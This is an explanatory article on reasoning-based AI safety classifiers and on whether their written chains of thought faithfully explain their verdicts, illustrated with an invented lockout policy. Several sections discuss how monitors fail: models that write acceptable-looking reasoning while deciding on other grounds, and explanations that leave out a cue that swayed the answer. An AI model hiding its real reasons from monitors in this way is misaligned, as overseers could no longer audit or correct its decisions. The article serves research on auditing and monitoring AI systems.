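# Chain-of-thought reasoning in safety-classification pipelines, and whether its explanations are faithful

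## Chain-of-thought prompting and safety classifiers

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of content breaks a set of rules. The content may be a question to a chatbot, the chatbot's reply, a forum post or, in engineering, the description of a possible hazard. Older classifiers output only a label, called the verdict here. Many newer ones are language models that write several sentences of reasoning before the verdict, and their developers offer this reasoning as an explanation of the verdict. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it accurately represents the process that produced the verdict, and an explanation can read well without being faithful.

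### How a language model writes its reasoning

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The model takes the text so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, either the most probable token or a random draw weighted by the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt x and output tokens z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of the whole output is a product:

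P(z | x) = P(z₁ | x) · P(z₂ | x, z₁) · P(z₃ | x, z₁, z₂) · …

Everything the model has already written is part of its input for the next step. A model that has written "23 − 20 = 3" can use the 3 in the next line, whereas one that has to answer at once must do the whole calculation while computing the first token of its answer.

Chain-of-thought prompting gives a model worked examples so that it writes out its reasoning before answering. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, put eight such examples before each arithmetic question. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the sample answer shows the multiplication and addition that lead to 11. The model was then asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 after examples that gave only answers,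 but after worked examples it wrote out the steps and reached 9, the correct answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, worked examples more than doubled the scores of the largest models.

Wei and colleagues also tried to find out why chain-of-thought prompting worked. When a model wrote a row of dots before the answer, which gave it extra computation without any content, it did about as well as with no reasoning. The same was true when it wrote its reasoning after the answer. At least in arithmetic, the benefit came from writing out the steps in words before the answer. When the team read 50 chains that ended in a correct answer, 48 were sound and two had reached it by luck. They wrote that a chain suggests how the model might have reached its answer, but left a full account of the underlying computation as an open question.

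Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that chain-of-thought prompting can work without worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question to get the reasoning, then ran the model again with that reasoning in the prompt to get the answer. One GPT-3 model's score rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K but fell from 68.8% to 64.6% on a commonsense test. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which combined a survey of published results with tests of 14 models, found a similar pattern, with large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. These gains may not carry over to safety classification, which often involves neither.

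### Prompted, trained-in and native reasoning

In these early experiments, instructions or examples in the prompt led an ordinary model to reason in steps. Wei and colleagues saw gains only in models of roughly 100 billion parameters. According to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the size needed has since been shrinking, partly because developers now train models on chains of thought.

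A developer can also train a classifier to reason before it gives a label. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, had GPT-4o write reasoning for about 127,000 labelled safety examples, about 460,000 steps in total. They trained small Llama models to produce that reasoning and then the label. In a second round, they selected examples that the model labelled correctly only some of the time, and trained it to prefer the outputs that ended in the correct label.

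Native reasoning is the long passage of thinking that models usually marketed as reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, write before the reply, by default and on any subject. Many learned to do this through reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers on problems a program can check. The reply may contain a second, tidier set of steps. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, treat the thinking and the steps in the reply as separate variables, since either could influence the answer without the other.

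It is now hard to find a model that does not reason, which affects any comparison of a classifier "with" and "without" reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and show no working under any circumstances. The models still answered at length a third of the time. Three leading developers no longer allow reasoning to be switched off in their flagship models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, one commercial model gained 2.7 points from chain of thought when the researchers only asked for a direct answer as the baseline, and 16.0 points when they began the baseline answer for it and cut it off after a few words.

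### Classifiers that only label and classifiers that reason first

A guardrail is a classifier that screens the inputs or outputs of another AI system. Its policy is the set of written rules it is meant to apply. To build a traditional classifier, developers label thousands of examples under the policy and train a model on them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) points out that such a classifier is never given the policy itself. It learns whatever the examples labelled unsafe have in common, and developers must retrain it when the policy changes.

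*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) puts the rules in the prompt. The guardrail, built at Meta on a small Llama model, takes a numbered list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and outputs "safe" or "unsafe". Each word is a single token, so the probability of the first token also serves as a score. In the paper's example, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the assistant suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is unsafe under the criminal planning category. After "unsafe", the model lists the category but outputs no explanation.

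Like Llama Guard, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content, but it writes out its reasoning before giving a label, which Llama Guard does not. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches, and that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still label content more accurately than gpt-oss-safeguard. The section on pipelines covers how developers combine classifiers that need little compute with reasoning models that need more.

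### A running example

The following policy, request and output are invented, and later sections return to them. The policy governs help with entering buildings:

- E1. Content violates this policy if it seeks practical help in entering a building without the right to do so.
- E2. Help for people entering a home they own or rent is allowed.
- E3. If there are signs that the entry could put another person at risk, the content violates this policy even where E2 would allow it.

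A user writes to a chatbot: "My name is still on the lease, but my ex changed the locks last week. How do I open the door without a key while she's at work?" A guardrail that reasons first produces this trace:

> The user wants to open a locked door without a key. The user's name is on the lease, so E2 would normally allow help. But the other occupant changed the locks, and the user plans to enter while she is out. This suggests that she does not want the user there and may be at risk, so E3 applies.

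Its verdict is "violates", but the case is borderline because the same facts support another reading. A tenant with a valid lease might choose working hours to avoid a quarrel or to collect some clothes. A trace that gave more weight to the lease would end in "allowed", and a reasonable moderator could defend either verdict.

### What the order of writing implies

Let x stand for the input (the policy and the request together), r for the reasoning trace and y for the verdict. For a guardrail that reasons first, Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, writes the probability of the trace and the verdict together as a product of token probabilities, which comes to this:

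P(r, y | x) = P(r | x) · P(y | x, r)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes this trace, and the second is the probability that it then outputs this verdict given the input and the trace. A classifier that outputs only a label has the single term P(y | x).

In the formula, the trace comes before the verdict and is available to the step that produces it, but this does not imply that the trace affects the verdict. The same equation holds for any two random quantities, and the second factor contains x as well as r, so the model can base its verdict on the request and ignore the trace.

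Suppose two guardrails each produce the trace above, about risk, 80% of the time, and a trace in which the lease is decisive the other 20%. The first guardrail outputs "violates" 95% of the time after the risk trace and 5% of the time after the lease trace. The second outputs "violates" 77% of the time after either trace. Both flag the request 77% of the time overall, but the trace affects the verdict only in the first. Someone who saw one trace and one verdict could not tell which guardrail had produced them.

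Collecting more cases does not solve this by itself, because a plainly criminal request tends to produce both a trace about crime and an unsafe verdict. The two would be correlated even if neither influenced the other. Different causal structures can produce the same observations, as *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (2024) explains, and an intervention is needed to tell them apart. Fu and colleagues intervened by replacing parts of GPT-4's written reasoning with random content. The model's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 4.0% at multiplication, but only from 99.8% to 99.4% at addition. Accuracy therefore depended heavily on the written steps in multiplication and hardly at all in addition, although the factorisation is the same for both tasks.

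Even when a trace affects the verdict, only one of its sentences may be responsible. The example trace ends with "E3 applies", and a model could copy its verdict from those two words while the four sentences before them had no effect.

A related argument concerns the correct label rather than the model's label. The model generates the trace r from the input x, so r cannot contain information about the correct label that x lacks. Na grants that this is almost true by definition and has little bearing on computation. Writing out a subtraction adds no information to an arithmetic problem, but it still makes the problem easier.

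### Measuring a classifier

Guardrail evaluations usually treat unsafe content as the positive class, so a false positive is a harmless item that the classifier flags. The counts below are invented and cover 1,000 requests.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Safe requests | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged requests that are unsafe (80 out of 125, or 64%). Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of unsafe requests that the classifier flags (80 out of 100, or 80%). F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 71%. The false-positive rate is the share of safe requests that the classifier flags (45 out of 900, or 5%). Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 93.5%, but a classifier that passed every request would score 90%.

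When unsafe requests are rare, a classifier with a 5% false-positive rate can flag far more harmless requests than unsafe ones. If the same classifier screened 100,000 requests of which 100 were unsafe, it would catch 80 of them and flag 4,995 harmless ones. Operators therefore often fix the false-positive rate first, then measure recall at that rate. To do this, they choose a threshold for the classifier's score and flag only content that scores above it. In the table, a limit of 1% allows nine false alarms. If 50 of the 100 unsafe requests score above the threshold that meets this limit, recall at a 1% false-positive rate is 50%.

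Whether reasoning helps depends on how performance is measured. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) took the score from the probability of the label token, either immediately, so that the model could not reason first, or after the model had finished reasoning. Reasoning generally raised accuracy. But for a small Llama model trained on the GuardReasoner data, it lowered recall at a 1% false-positive rate from 40.0% to 13.8%. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards 0 and 1, so the model's mistakes had scores as extreme as its correct verdicts and no threshold could separate them.

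F1 results are mixed too. In tests of harmful prompts by Liu and colleagues, a chain-of-thought prompt raised GPT-4o's score from 70.0 to 78.0 but left GPT-4's almost unchanged, at 76.9 against 76.6. Na trained one small Llama model on the same data with and without the reasoning, and it scored 81.35 with it and 81.42 without. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the benchmarks may be too easy for reasoning to help. Still, developers cannot assume that reasoning will improve the labels, and much of the case for a written trace rests on its use as an explanation.

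### What people want from the explanation

Auditors want to know why a classifier gave a verdict, and whether it would do the same in similar cases. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents the model's reasoning as a way to find out. The model puts its reasoning in one channel and its formatted verdict in another, and a moderation system can log the policy category and the model's rationale. The guide also suggests asking the model to decide and then justify the decision in a sentence or two. A single call can therefore return two explanations, a trace written before the verdict and a justification written after it, and nothing guarantees they agree.

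An appeal places a different demand on the explanation, which must identify what caused the verdict. In the example, a user told that the request failed because of a risk to the other occupant might reply that the occupant has agreed to the visit in writing. If the guardrail actually reacted to the phrase "without a key", that reply doesn't address the problem, and the appeal will probably fail.

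Policy writers use the reasoning to find faults in the rules. OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023) describes a procedure in which experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same set from the policy alone, and the experts ask it for the reasoning behind each disagreement. They then clarify the policy's wording and repeat the process. In the lease case, they might find that E3 doesn't define what counts as a sign of risk, and add a definition. The definition would be worth adding even if the explanation were inaccurate, because anyone can see that E3 lacks one. Whether it would change the guardrail's next verdict depends on whether E3 influenced the last one.

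Na suggests using less compute by screening with a classifier that only outputs labels and having a separate step write a rationale on request. That would give a moderator something to read, but an auditor or someone appealing a decision would have more reason to object, since the step that wrote the rationale would have taken no part in the decision.

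## How reasoning is built into the layers of a safety pipeline

Large operators often connect several classifiers in a pipeline. Each stage, or layer, has its own question and input, and a later stage uses its output. Developers have added written reasoning at different points. Where they add it affects the cost and determines which verdicts have an explanation.

### A reasoning model behind faster classifiers

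OpenAI's internal reasoning classifier, Safety Reasoner, often works as the second layer of a cascade. In areas such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI first runs small, fast classifiers that decide only whether content belongs to the area. Safety Reasoner then applies a written policy to the content they select.

The small classifiers need high recall because an unsafe request they miss never reaches the second layer. Their false alarms matter less, since Safety Reasoner can clear them. Suppose 100,000 requests include 100 unsafe ones, and the first layer has a recall of 98% and a false-positive rate of 10% (all figures are invented). It passes on 98 unsafe requests and 9,990 harmless ones. If the second layer has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2% on these requests, the cascade catches about 88 unsafe requests and flags about 200 harmless ones. If the reasoning model uses 100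 times as much compute per request as the small classifier, the cascade uses about 11% of the compute needed for the reasoning model to review everything.

In this example, 89,912 requests pass with no written reasoning, including two unsafe ones. For the rest, the trace covers only the second decision, which the reasoning model makes. A small classifier might select the lease request because of the words "without a key", and the reasoning model might then flag it under E3. An auditor could not learn from the trace why the classifier selected this request and not similar ones.

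OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning on labelling tasks, rewarding it when its judgement matched that of human experts. OpenAI writes that this taught the model to reason about how the policy leads to its judgement. But the reward, as described, depends on the judgement, so the model would get the same reward for misreading the policy as for reasoning soundly, as long as it reached the experts' label.

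OpenAI often launches a model with strict policies and a lot of compute for Safety Reasoner, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. In some launches before October 2025, safety reasoning used as much as 16% of total compute.

The timing of these checks also varies. For image generation and the video model Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks outputs step by step and blocks unsafe ones in real time. In some other cases it runs asynchronously, so the user gets a reply without waiting for the check, and the system can intervene later. In the lease example, the user might have read how to open the lock before the check finished.

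### The open version and its accuracy

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight implementation of the same approach that anyone can download and run. It comes in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, both fine-tuned from OpenAI's general gpt-oss models. Developers decide what to do with the model's verdict.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) compares the two safeguard models with other models on an internal test and two public datasets. In the internal test, each model received several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model labeled it correctly under every policy.

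| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation set | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The scoring is strict, so an accuracy of 46.3% is better than it sounds. A model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven policies, with independent errors, would score 48%. At 85% per policy, it would score 32%. The gap of almost 14 points between gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and the general model it came from could therefore reflect a modest improvement on each policy, which would fit the gains of two or three points on the public datasets.

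OpenAI lists two limitations. The model is less accurate than well-trained classifiers, as described earlier, so training a classifier may be worthwhile for more complex risks. The model can also be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content, which is why OpenAI runs small classifiers before Safety Reasoner.

Developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, but a longer trace doesn't necessarily give a better verdict. In *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) ran the 20b model on six test sets. At low effort it wrote about 200 tokens per item, took 8 seconds and had an average F1 of 90.5. At high effort it wrote about 1,600 tokens and took 63 seconds, and its F1 fell to 82.0.

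### What OpenAI tells developers about the trace

In its announcement of gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI tells developers they can review the chain of thought to understand how the model reaches its decisions. OpenAI's technical report, published the same day, warns that the chain of thought can contain hallucinated content, including language that does not reflect the policy in the prompt.

The report links the warning to OpenAI's decision not to put direct optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, meaning that it did not train the model to make its reasoning look a certain way. A model penalised for unacceptable reasoning could learn to write acceptable reasoning while still deciding on other grounds. OpenAI also cites a position paper, which it signed with several other laboratories, urging developers to consider how their decisions affect the monitoring of chains of thought. The drawback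 of leaving the reasoning unrestricted is that some of it may be wrong.

The two statements can both be true. Suppose the trace for the lease request cites a rule E4 against advice on locks, but the policy has no E4. If the invented rule led to the verdict, the trace is wrong about the policy but accurate about the decision, so it is still useful to a developer. If the rule did not lead to the verdict, adding a sentence to the policy that allows some advice on locks might not change the verdict.

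A developer can find an invented rule by comparing the trace with the policy, but it takes an experiment to tell whether the rule affected the verdict, and neither document includes one. OpenAI's advice to read the trace therefore depends on the trace being faithful, which the company's published evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard do not test.

### Training a guardrail to reason about every item

GuardReasoner writes reasoning for every item it receives, then labels whether the user's request is harmful, whether the AI system's response is harmful, and whether the response is a refusal. Liu and colleagues started from four public datasets that had labels but no reasoning. They gave GPT-4o each request and response with the correct labels, and asked it to write reasoning that was consistent with those labels and broken into the smallest possible steps.

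GPT-4o therefore had the label before it wrote the first step of its reasoning. For the lease request, it could have argued for "harmful" by citing the changed locks, or just as fluently for "unharmful" by citing the lease.

The first training stage is supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to make the example outputs more probable. For an instruction I, a request X, a response S, reasoning R and labels Y, the model minimises the average over all examples of:

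−log P(R, Y | I, X, S)

The finished 8-billion-parameter model writes about 260 tokens per query, most of them reasoning, while a version that only gives labels writes about 17. Most of the training tokens in this stage therefore teach the model to write reasoning like GPT-4o's rather than to assign labels.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected. The model from the first stage answers each training item several times, with some randomness. Items that get both correct and incorrect answers probably lie near the boundary between harmful and harmless. For each of these, Liu and colleagues use a correct answer as the preferred output and an incorrect answer as the rejected output. Three more models, each trained on a different part of the data, supply more such items. The 8B model's training set had about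 15,000 pairs.

For each pair, the model minimises:

−α · log σ( β · log[P(good) / P_ref(good)] − β · log[P(bad) / P_ref(bad)] )

P(good) and P(bad) are the probabilities that the model gives to the preferred and rejected outputs, and P_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model. σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the reference. The loss falls when the model raises the probability of the good output, relative to the reference, more than that of the bad one. The weight α lies between 0.8 and 1.2 and is higher for items that the model usually got wrong.

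Each output in a pair includes reasoning, but which output counts as good depends only on the labels. If the model reached the correct label through a bad argument, the second stage could reinforce that argument.

Across the three tasks, the 8B model averaged an F1 of 83.3 after the first stage and 84.0 after the second. Liu and colleagues compare this with a model trained on the same four datasets without reasoning, which scored only 67.5. That baseline is unusually weak. A label-only model trained on just one of the datasets scored 78.9, mainly because it was much better at detecting refusals. The model trained with both reasoning and preference training beat this one by about five points. Na's label-only model matched the GuardReasoner recipe, which is another reason to doubt that the reasoning itself produced the whole improvement.

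The added processing time is also uncertain. The 8B model wrote 15 times as many tokens as the label-only version, but on one H100 GPU it took only 36 milliseconds per query, compared with 14. *LPG* (2026), which also covers GuardReasoner, found written chains of thought to be more than ten times slower. The slowdown may depend on how many queries the software processes in parallel.

Liu and colleagues also had three annotators relabel items that the model had apparently got wrong, with its prediction and reasoning in front of them. Against the new labels, the model's average F1 rose from 84.1 to 91.0. But the annotators reviewed only the model's apparent errors, so a changed label would normally count in its favour. They could also have raised the score by accepting persuasive reasoning for a wrong verdict. Liu and colleagues call the test a "crude proxy" for explainability and acknowledge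 that they did not evaluate whether the reasoning agrees with the prediction.

### Several reasoning fields in one answer

AdaGuard, a guardrail developed at Capital One, divides its reasoning into named fields. It receives a user's input and a numbered list of policies, and gives a verdict of "violation" or "compliance" on each. With full reasoning on, it writes one field about the input, then three for each policy. The table gives an invented example of what it might write if the whole entry policy, E1 to E3, were a single item on the list.

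| Field | What the model has to work out | Possible output for the lease request |
|---|---|---|
| Input understanding | What the user is asking for | The user wants to open a locked door without a key while the other occupant is at work. The user is still on the lease. The other occupant changed the locks last week. |
| Policy understanding | What the policy covers | E1 forbids practical help with entering a building without the right to do so. E2 allows help for owners and tenants. E3 overrides E2 if there are signs of risk to another person. |
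| Input compliance understanding | How the policy applies to the input | The lease would bring the request under E2. The changed locks and the timing suggest that the other occupant does not want the user there and may be at risk, so E3 applies. |
| Answer | The verdict | Violation |

The fields make it easier to locate a disagreement. A moderator who would allow the request could accept the first two fields and object only to the third, where the model treats changed locks as a sign of risk. If the second field had left out E2, the model would have misread the policy.

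As with a single trace, each field can influence the ones after it, but the model could still base its verdict on the original request alone. The field names describe what the model should do at each point, but the format cannot guarantee that the model does it.

The prompt also tells AdaGuard to judge each policy in isolation. But the model writes its whole answer as one text, so by the third policy its input already includes its verdicts on the first two. The instruction also means that developers need to put rules that refer to each other in the same policy. If E1, E2 and E3 were separate policies, the model would have to judge E3 without considering E2, although E3 is an exception to E2. Nothing could violate E2 as a separate policy, because it only grants permission.

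Developers can turn the reasoning off, in which case AdaGuard outputs only verdicts, or let the model choose. In the automatic mode, it writes the input field and then rates the difficulty of each policy as high or low. It writes the policy and compliance fields only if the difficulty is high. In tests of a version built on a small Gemma model, Kazemi Rad and colleagues measured these average costs per item:

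| Mode | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 116 | 2.6 s |
| Automatic | 669 | 7.5 s |
| Reasoning on | 1,069 | 11.6 s |

To create difficulty labels for training, three language models each gave 32 verdicts on every pair of input and policy. A pair counted as difficult if any model's more common verdict made up less than 85% of its answers, so a split of 27 to 5 was enough but 28 to 4 was not. The lease request would probably count as difficult, since reasonable readers disagree about it. For pairs that AdaGuard rates as easy, an auditor gets a description of the input but no explanation of how the policy applies. If AdaGuard wrongly rates a hard pair as easy, the auditor lacks that explanation in a case where it would be most useful.

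A Gemma model wrote AdaGuard's training examples, giving the reasoning fields before the verdict, and gpt-oss-120b checked the result. GPT-4o, which wrote the reasoning for GuardReasoner's examples, had the correct labels from the start. In a later stage of training, a language model also grades AdaGuard's reasoning, and the grade affects the reward. This puts direct pressure on the written trace, which OpenAI chose to avoid with gpt-oss-safeguard.

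### Newer designs from 2026

Other developers have tried to reserve long reasoning for difficult cases. SingGuard, which Kazemi Rad and colleagues describe as the closest earlier system to AdaGuard, checks content rule by rule. In its hybrid mode, it stops early if its confidence passes a fixed threshold. AdaGuard instead learns during training when to write out its reasoning.

ARBITER, the guardrail in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026), generates a safe and an unsafe interpretation of a prompt, then weighs them. For the lease request, it might describe a tenant who wants to collect some clothes and a former partner who intends to wait inside. A moderator could then compare both readings, whereas the trace in the running example never mentions the clothes. ARBITER also learns from reasoning it generated itself, so its training did not require a larger model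 like GPT-4o to write the examples.

LR-Guard, from *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), uses the same three stages, a safe reading, an unsafe reading and a deliberation, but does not write them out. It adds learned tokens for each stage to the input and processes everything in one pass, so the reasoning takes place in the model's internal states. If someone asks for an explanation, a second set of trained weights, the reconstruction adapter, uses the stored states to write a readable trace for the chosen stage.

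The adapter's explanation is more closely connected to the decision than a rationale written on request in a separate step, as Na proposes, because the adapter works from states the classifier computed for that input. But the explanation is written after the verdict, so it cannot have influenced the decision, and its accuracy depends on whether the adapter translates those states correctly. An adapter trained on a teacher model's written reasoning might produce a convincing trace like the teacher's even when the classifier relied on something else.

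## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

Some researchers call an explanation unfaithful when the model decided on other grounds, some when the explanation leaves out a cause, and some when its argument is bad. An auditor needs to distinguish these problems because each requires a different check.

### Faithful, plausible and correct

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes the process behind a verdict, which is different from being plausible, or convincing to people. To illustrate the danger of confusing the two, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but wrong about the model, the judge may give weight to a factor that played no part in the prediction, whereas an obviously bad explanation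 would have made the judge cautious.

People cannot test whether an explanation is faithful by reading and rating it, so moderators who rate traces are measuring plausibility. Anyone who could tell from the text whether it matched the model's process would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

An explanation can help users make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task by trusting the predictions that came with highlighted content words, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model made those predictions.

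Faithfulness is also separate from whether the verdict is correct. An explanation can faithfully describe what caused a wrong verdict, and those causes are often what auditors most want to know. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent association between unfaithfulness and whether the answer was correct, though unfaithfulness in the answer step rose with the model's uncertainty about the answer.

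Reasoning does not have to be faithful to be useful. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) compared a driving model on 200 scenes before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate driving paths. The planned path often improved even where an annotator judged that the written reasoning had stayed the same or got worse.

### Behavioural and mechanistic faithfulness

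Researchers assess behavioural faithfulness from a model's inputs and outputs. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge an explanation by how much it helps someone else predict the model's answers to similar questions. In their test, the observer is another model. It sees a question and the first model's answer, then predicts the answer to a slightly different question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

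(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 80% to 85%, the score is 0.25. For the lease request, an observer who read the trace about risk would probably predict that the guardrail would allow the request if the other occupant had agreed to the visit. If the guardrail still flagged it, the trace would have misled the observer.

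Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that tests based on inputs and outputs measure only self-consistency. A model could produce its answer by one internal route and its explanation by another, and the two could still agree. In their view, self-consistency is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, and nobody can judge faithfulness without looking inside the model. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) defends the tests. If a change to the input changes the output, the experimenter has learned that the model's process depends on that part of the input, and can check whether the explanation reflects this. This defence works for identifying which factors matter, but leaves open how they led to the answer.

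Mechanistic faithfulness concerns how the model computes its action, and Foutter and colleagues define it by intervention. If an experimenter overwrites one step of the trace, the action must change as the new step implies, and the original input must not be able to restore the old action by another route. For example, if the experimenter changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right. A trace can fit both the scene and the action without passing this test, because the model may have computed the action without using the trace. Since an experimenter can edit a trace without examining the model's internals, other researchers would call some tests of this kind behavioural rather than mechanistic.

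Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert had concluded that a particular wrong option was correct. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often, but they rarely mentioned it when asked afterwards to explain their answers. The text of an explanation doesn't show whether the computation behind it ignored the cue or used it without naming it, and evidence from inside a model can also mislead.

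Eftekharizadeh therefore searched the models' internal activations. In the strongest case, a pattern in one model's activations predicted the cue almost perfectly, and altering that pattern shifted the explanation's next-word probabilities. But altering a pattern fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels produced 61% to 76% of that shift, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the cue had named. The accurate prediction does not show that the explanation used the cue either, because a model can hold information about a cause without using it. Eftekharizadeh concludes that these results neither establish nor rule out that the explanation used the cue.

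*SIFT* (2026) treats faithfulness as a yes-or-no question of whether the computation described in the trace caused the answer. It points out that nobody can observe this directly, so researchers approximate it, for example by planting a cause they know to be decisive. Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies the process it describes and almost none would meet a strict standard.

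### Four premises behind reading the trace

In the model card OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the company offers developers "complete access to the model's reasoning process" and says that this makes debugging easier and increases trust in policy decisions. Developers certainly get the text. For the text to tell an auditor why the guardrail flagged an item, and whether the policy supports the verdict, four premises have to hold:

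1. Dependence: the verdict would change if the content of the reasoning changed in a relevant way.
2. Acknowledgement: the reasoning mentions the factors that moved the verdict.
3. Policy grounding: the reasoning applies the written policy correctly.
4. Entailment: the verdict follows from the reasoning as written.

Any one of the four can fail while the others hold. Suppose the changed locks in the lease request determine the verdict before the guardrail writes the trace about risk. The trace mentions the locks, gives a reasonable reading of E3 and supports the verdict. But if a developer replaced it with a trace that favoured the lease, the verdict would still be "violates". Dependence fails, and the auditor learns the true cause only because the trace happens to match a decision made without it.

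Acknowledgement fails if the words "without a key" determine which trace the guardrail writes. In that case, the same guardrail would have written about the lease and allowed the request if the user had asked "How do I get in while she's at work?" The verdict depends on the trace, the trace applies E3 defensibly, and "violates" follows from it, but an auditor reading the trace would not learn that the phrase changed the verdict.

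A guardrail could also misread E2 and write: "The user rents this home. E2 covers only owners, so E1 applies." If it flagged the request for that reason, and would have allowed the same request from an owner, the explanation would fail only on policy grounding. As with the invented rule E4 in the earlier example, a developer could see from the trace what to fix, but the trace would not justify the verdict.

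Entailment fails if the original trace ends with "E3 applies" but the verdict is "allowed", because the verdict contradicts the trace. This could happen if the step that produces the verdict is influenced by the sentence about the lease but not by the conclusion. The verdict still depends on the trace, since it would be "violates" without the lease sentence. The trace also includes the lease, which changed the verdict, and applies the policy correctly.

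Dependence and acknowledgement concern faithfulness, while policy grounding and entailment concern the quality of the argument. An auditor can spot a misread rule or a contradiction by reading the trace carefully, but may need an experiment to discover that the trace had no influence on the classification or left out the phrase that decided it.

### Hard cases

Two guardrails could produce identical traces and verdicts on every request so far, even if one applies E3 and the other flags anything that contains "without a key" and then writes a trace to fit the verdict. They would agree because the phrase has so far appeared in every request that showed signs of risk and in no others.

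Jacovi and Goldberg identify a common assumption in research on faithfulness, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, agreement on past requests alone does not show that two guardrails reason the same way. A new user might write, "I live alone and I've locked myself out. How do I get in without a key?" The guardrail that applies E3 would allow this, and the keyword matcher would flag it, perhaps with a trace that describes a made-up danger. A developer could also delete E3 from the policy and see which guardrail continued to flag the old requests. Without such a test, the records would not show that the same explanation was faithful for one guardrail and unfaithful for the other.

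A harder problem arises when a verdict has two causes and either would have been enough. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. A test that removes one cause at a time would find that neither rock broke the bottle, because the other rock would still have broken it.

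A guardrail could have the same structure if both the trace about risk and the phrase "without a key" were enough for "violates". An experimenter who varied each of them separately would get these verdicts:

| | Trace about risk | Trace about the lease |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase in the request | Violates | Violates |
| Phrase removed | Violates | Allowed |

For the original request (top left), changing only the trace doesn't change the verdict, so the trace looks irrelevant. Removing only the phrase doesn't change the verdict either. Mueller recommends testing causes in combination, and adding a suspected cause where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present. In the bottom row, where the request lacks the phrase, adding the trace about risk changes the verdict from "allowed" to "violates", which shows that the trace has an influence.

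Sometimes a second cause acts only when the first is missing. Mueller notes that researchers had already seen this inside language models, where disabling one component causes another to take over. In 2024 nobody had yet shown two simultaneous, fully redundant causes in a large language model. More often, each cause shifts the output a little and the effects add up. Recording the verdict's probability as well as its label therefore helps, because replacing the trace might lower the probability of "violates" from 99% to 85% without changing the label.

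When two causes are each sufficient for the classification, the trace correctly gives one and omits the other. An appeal based on the other occupant's written consent would then fail because the omitted cause would still be sufficient, even though the trace was right about the risk.

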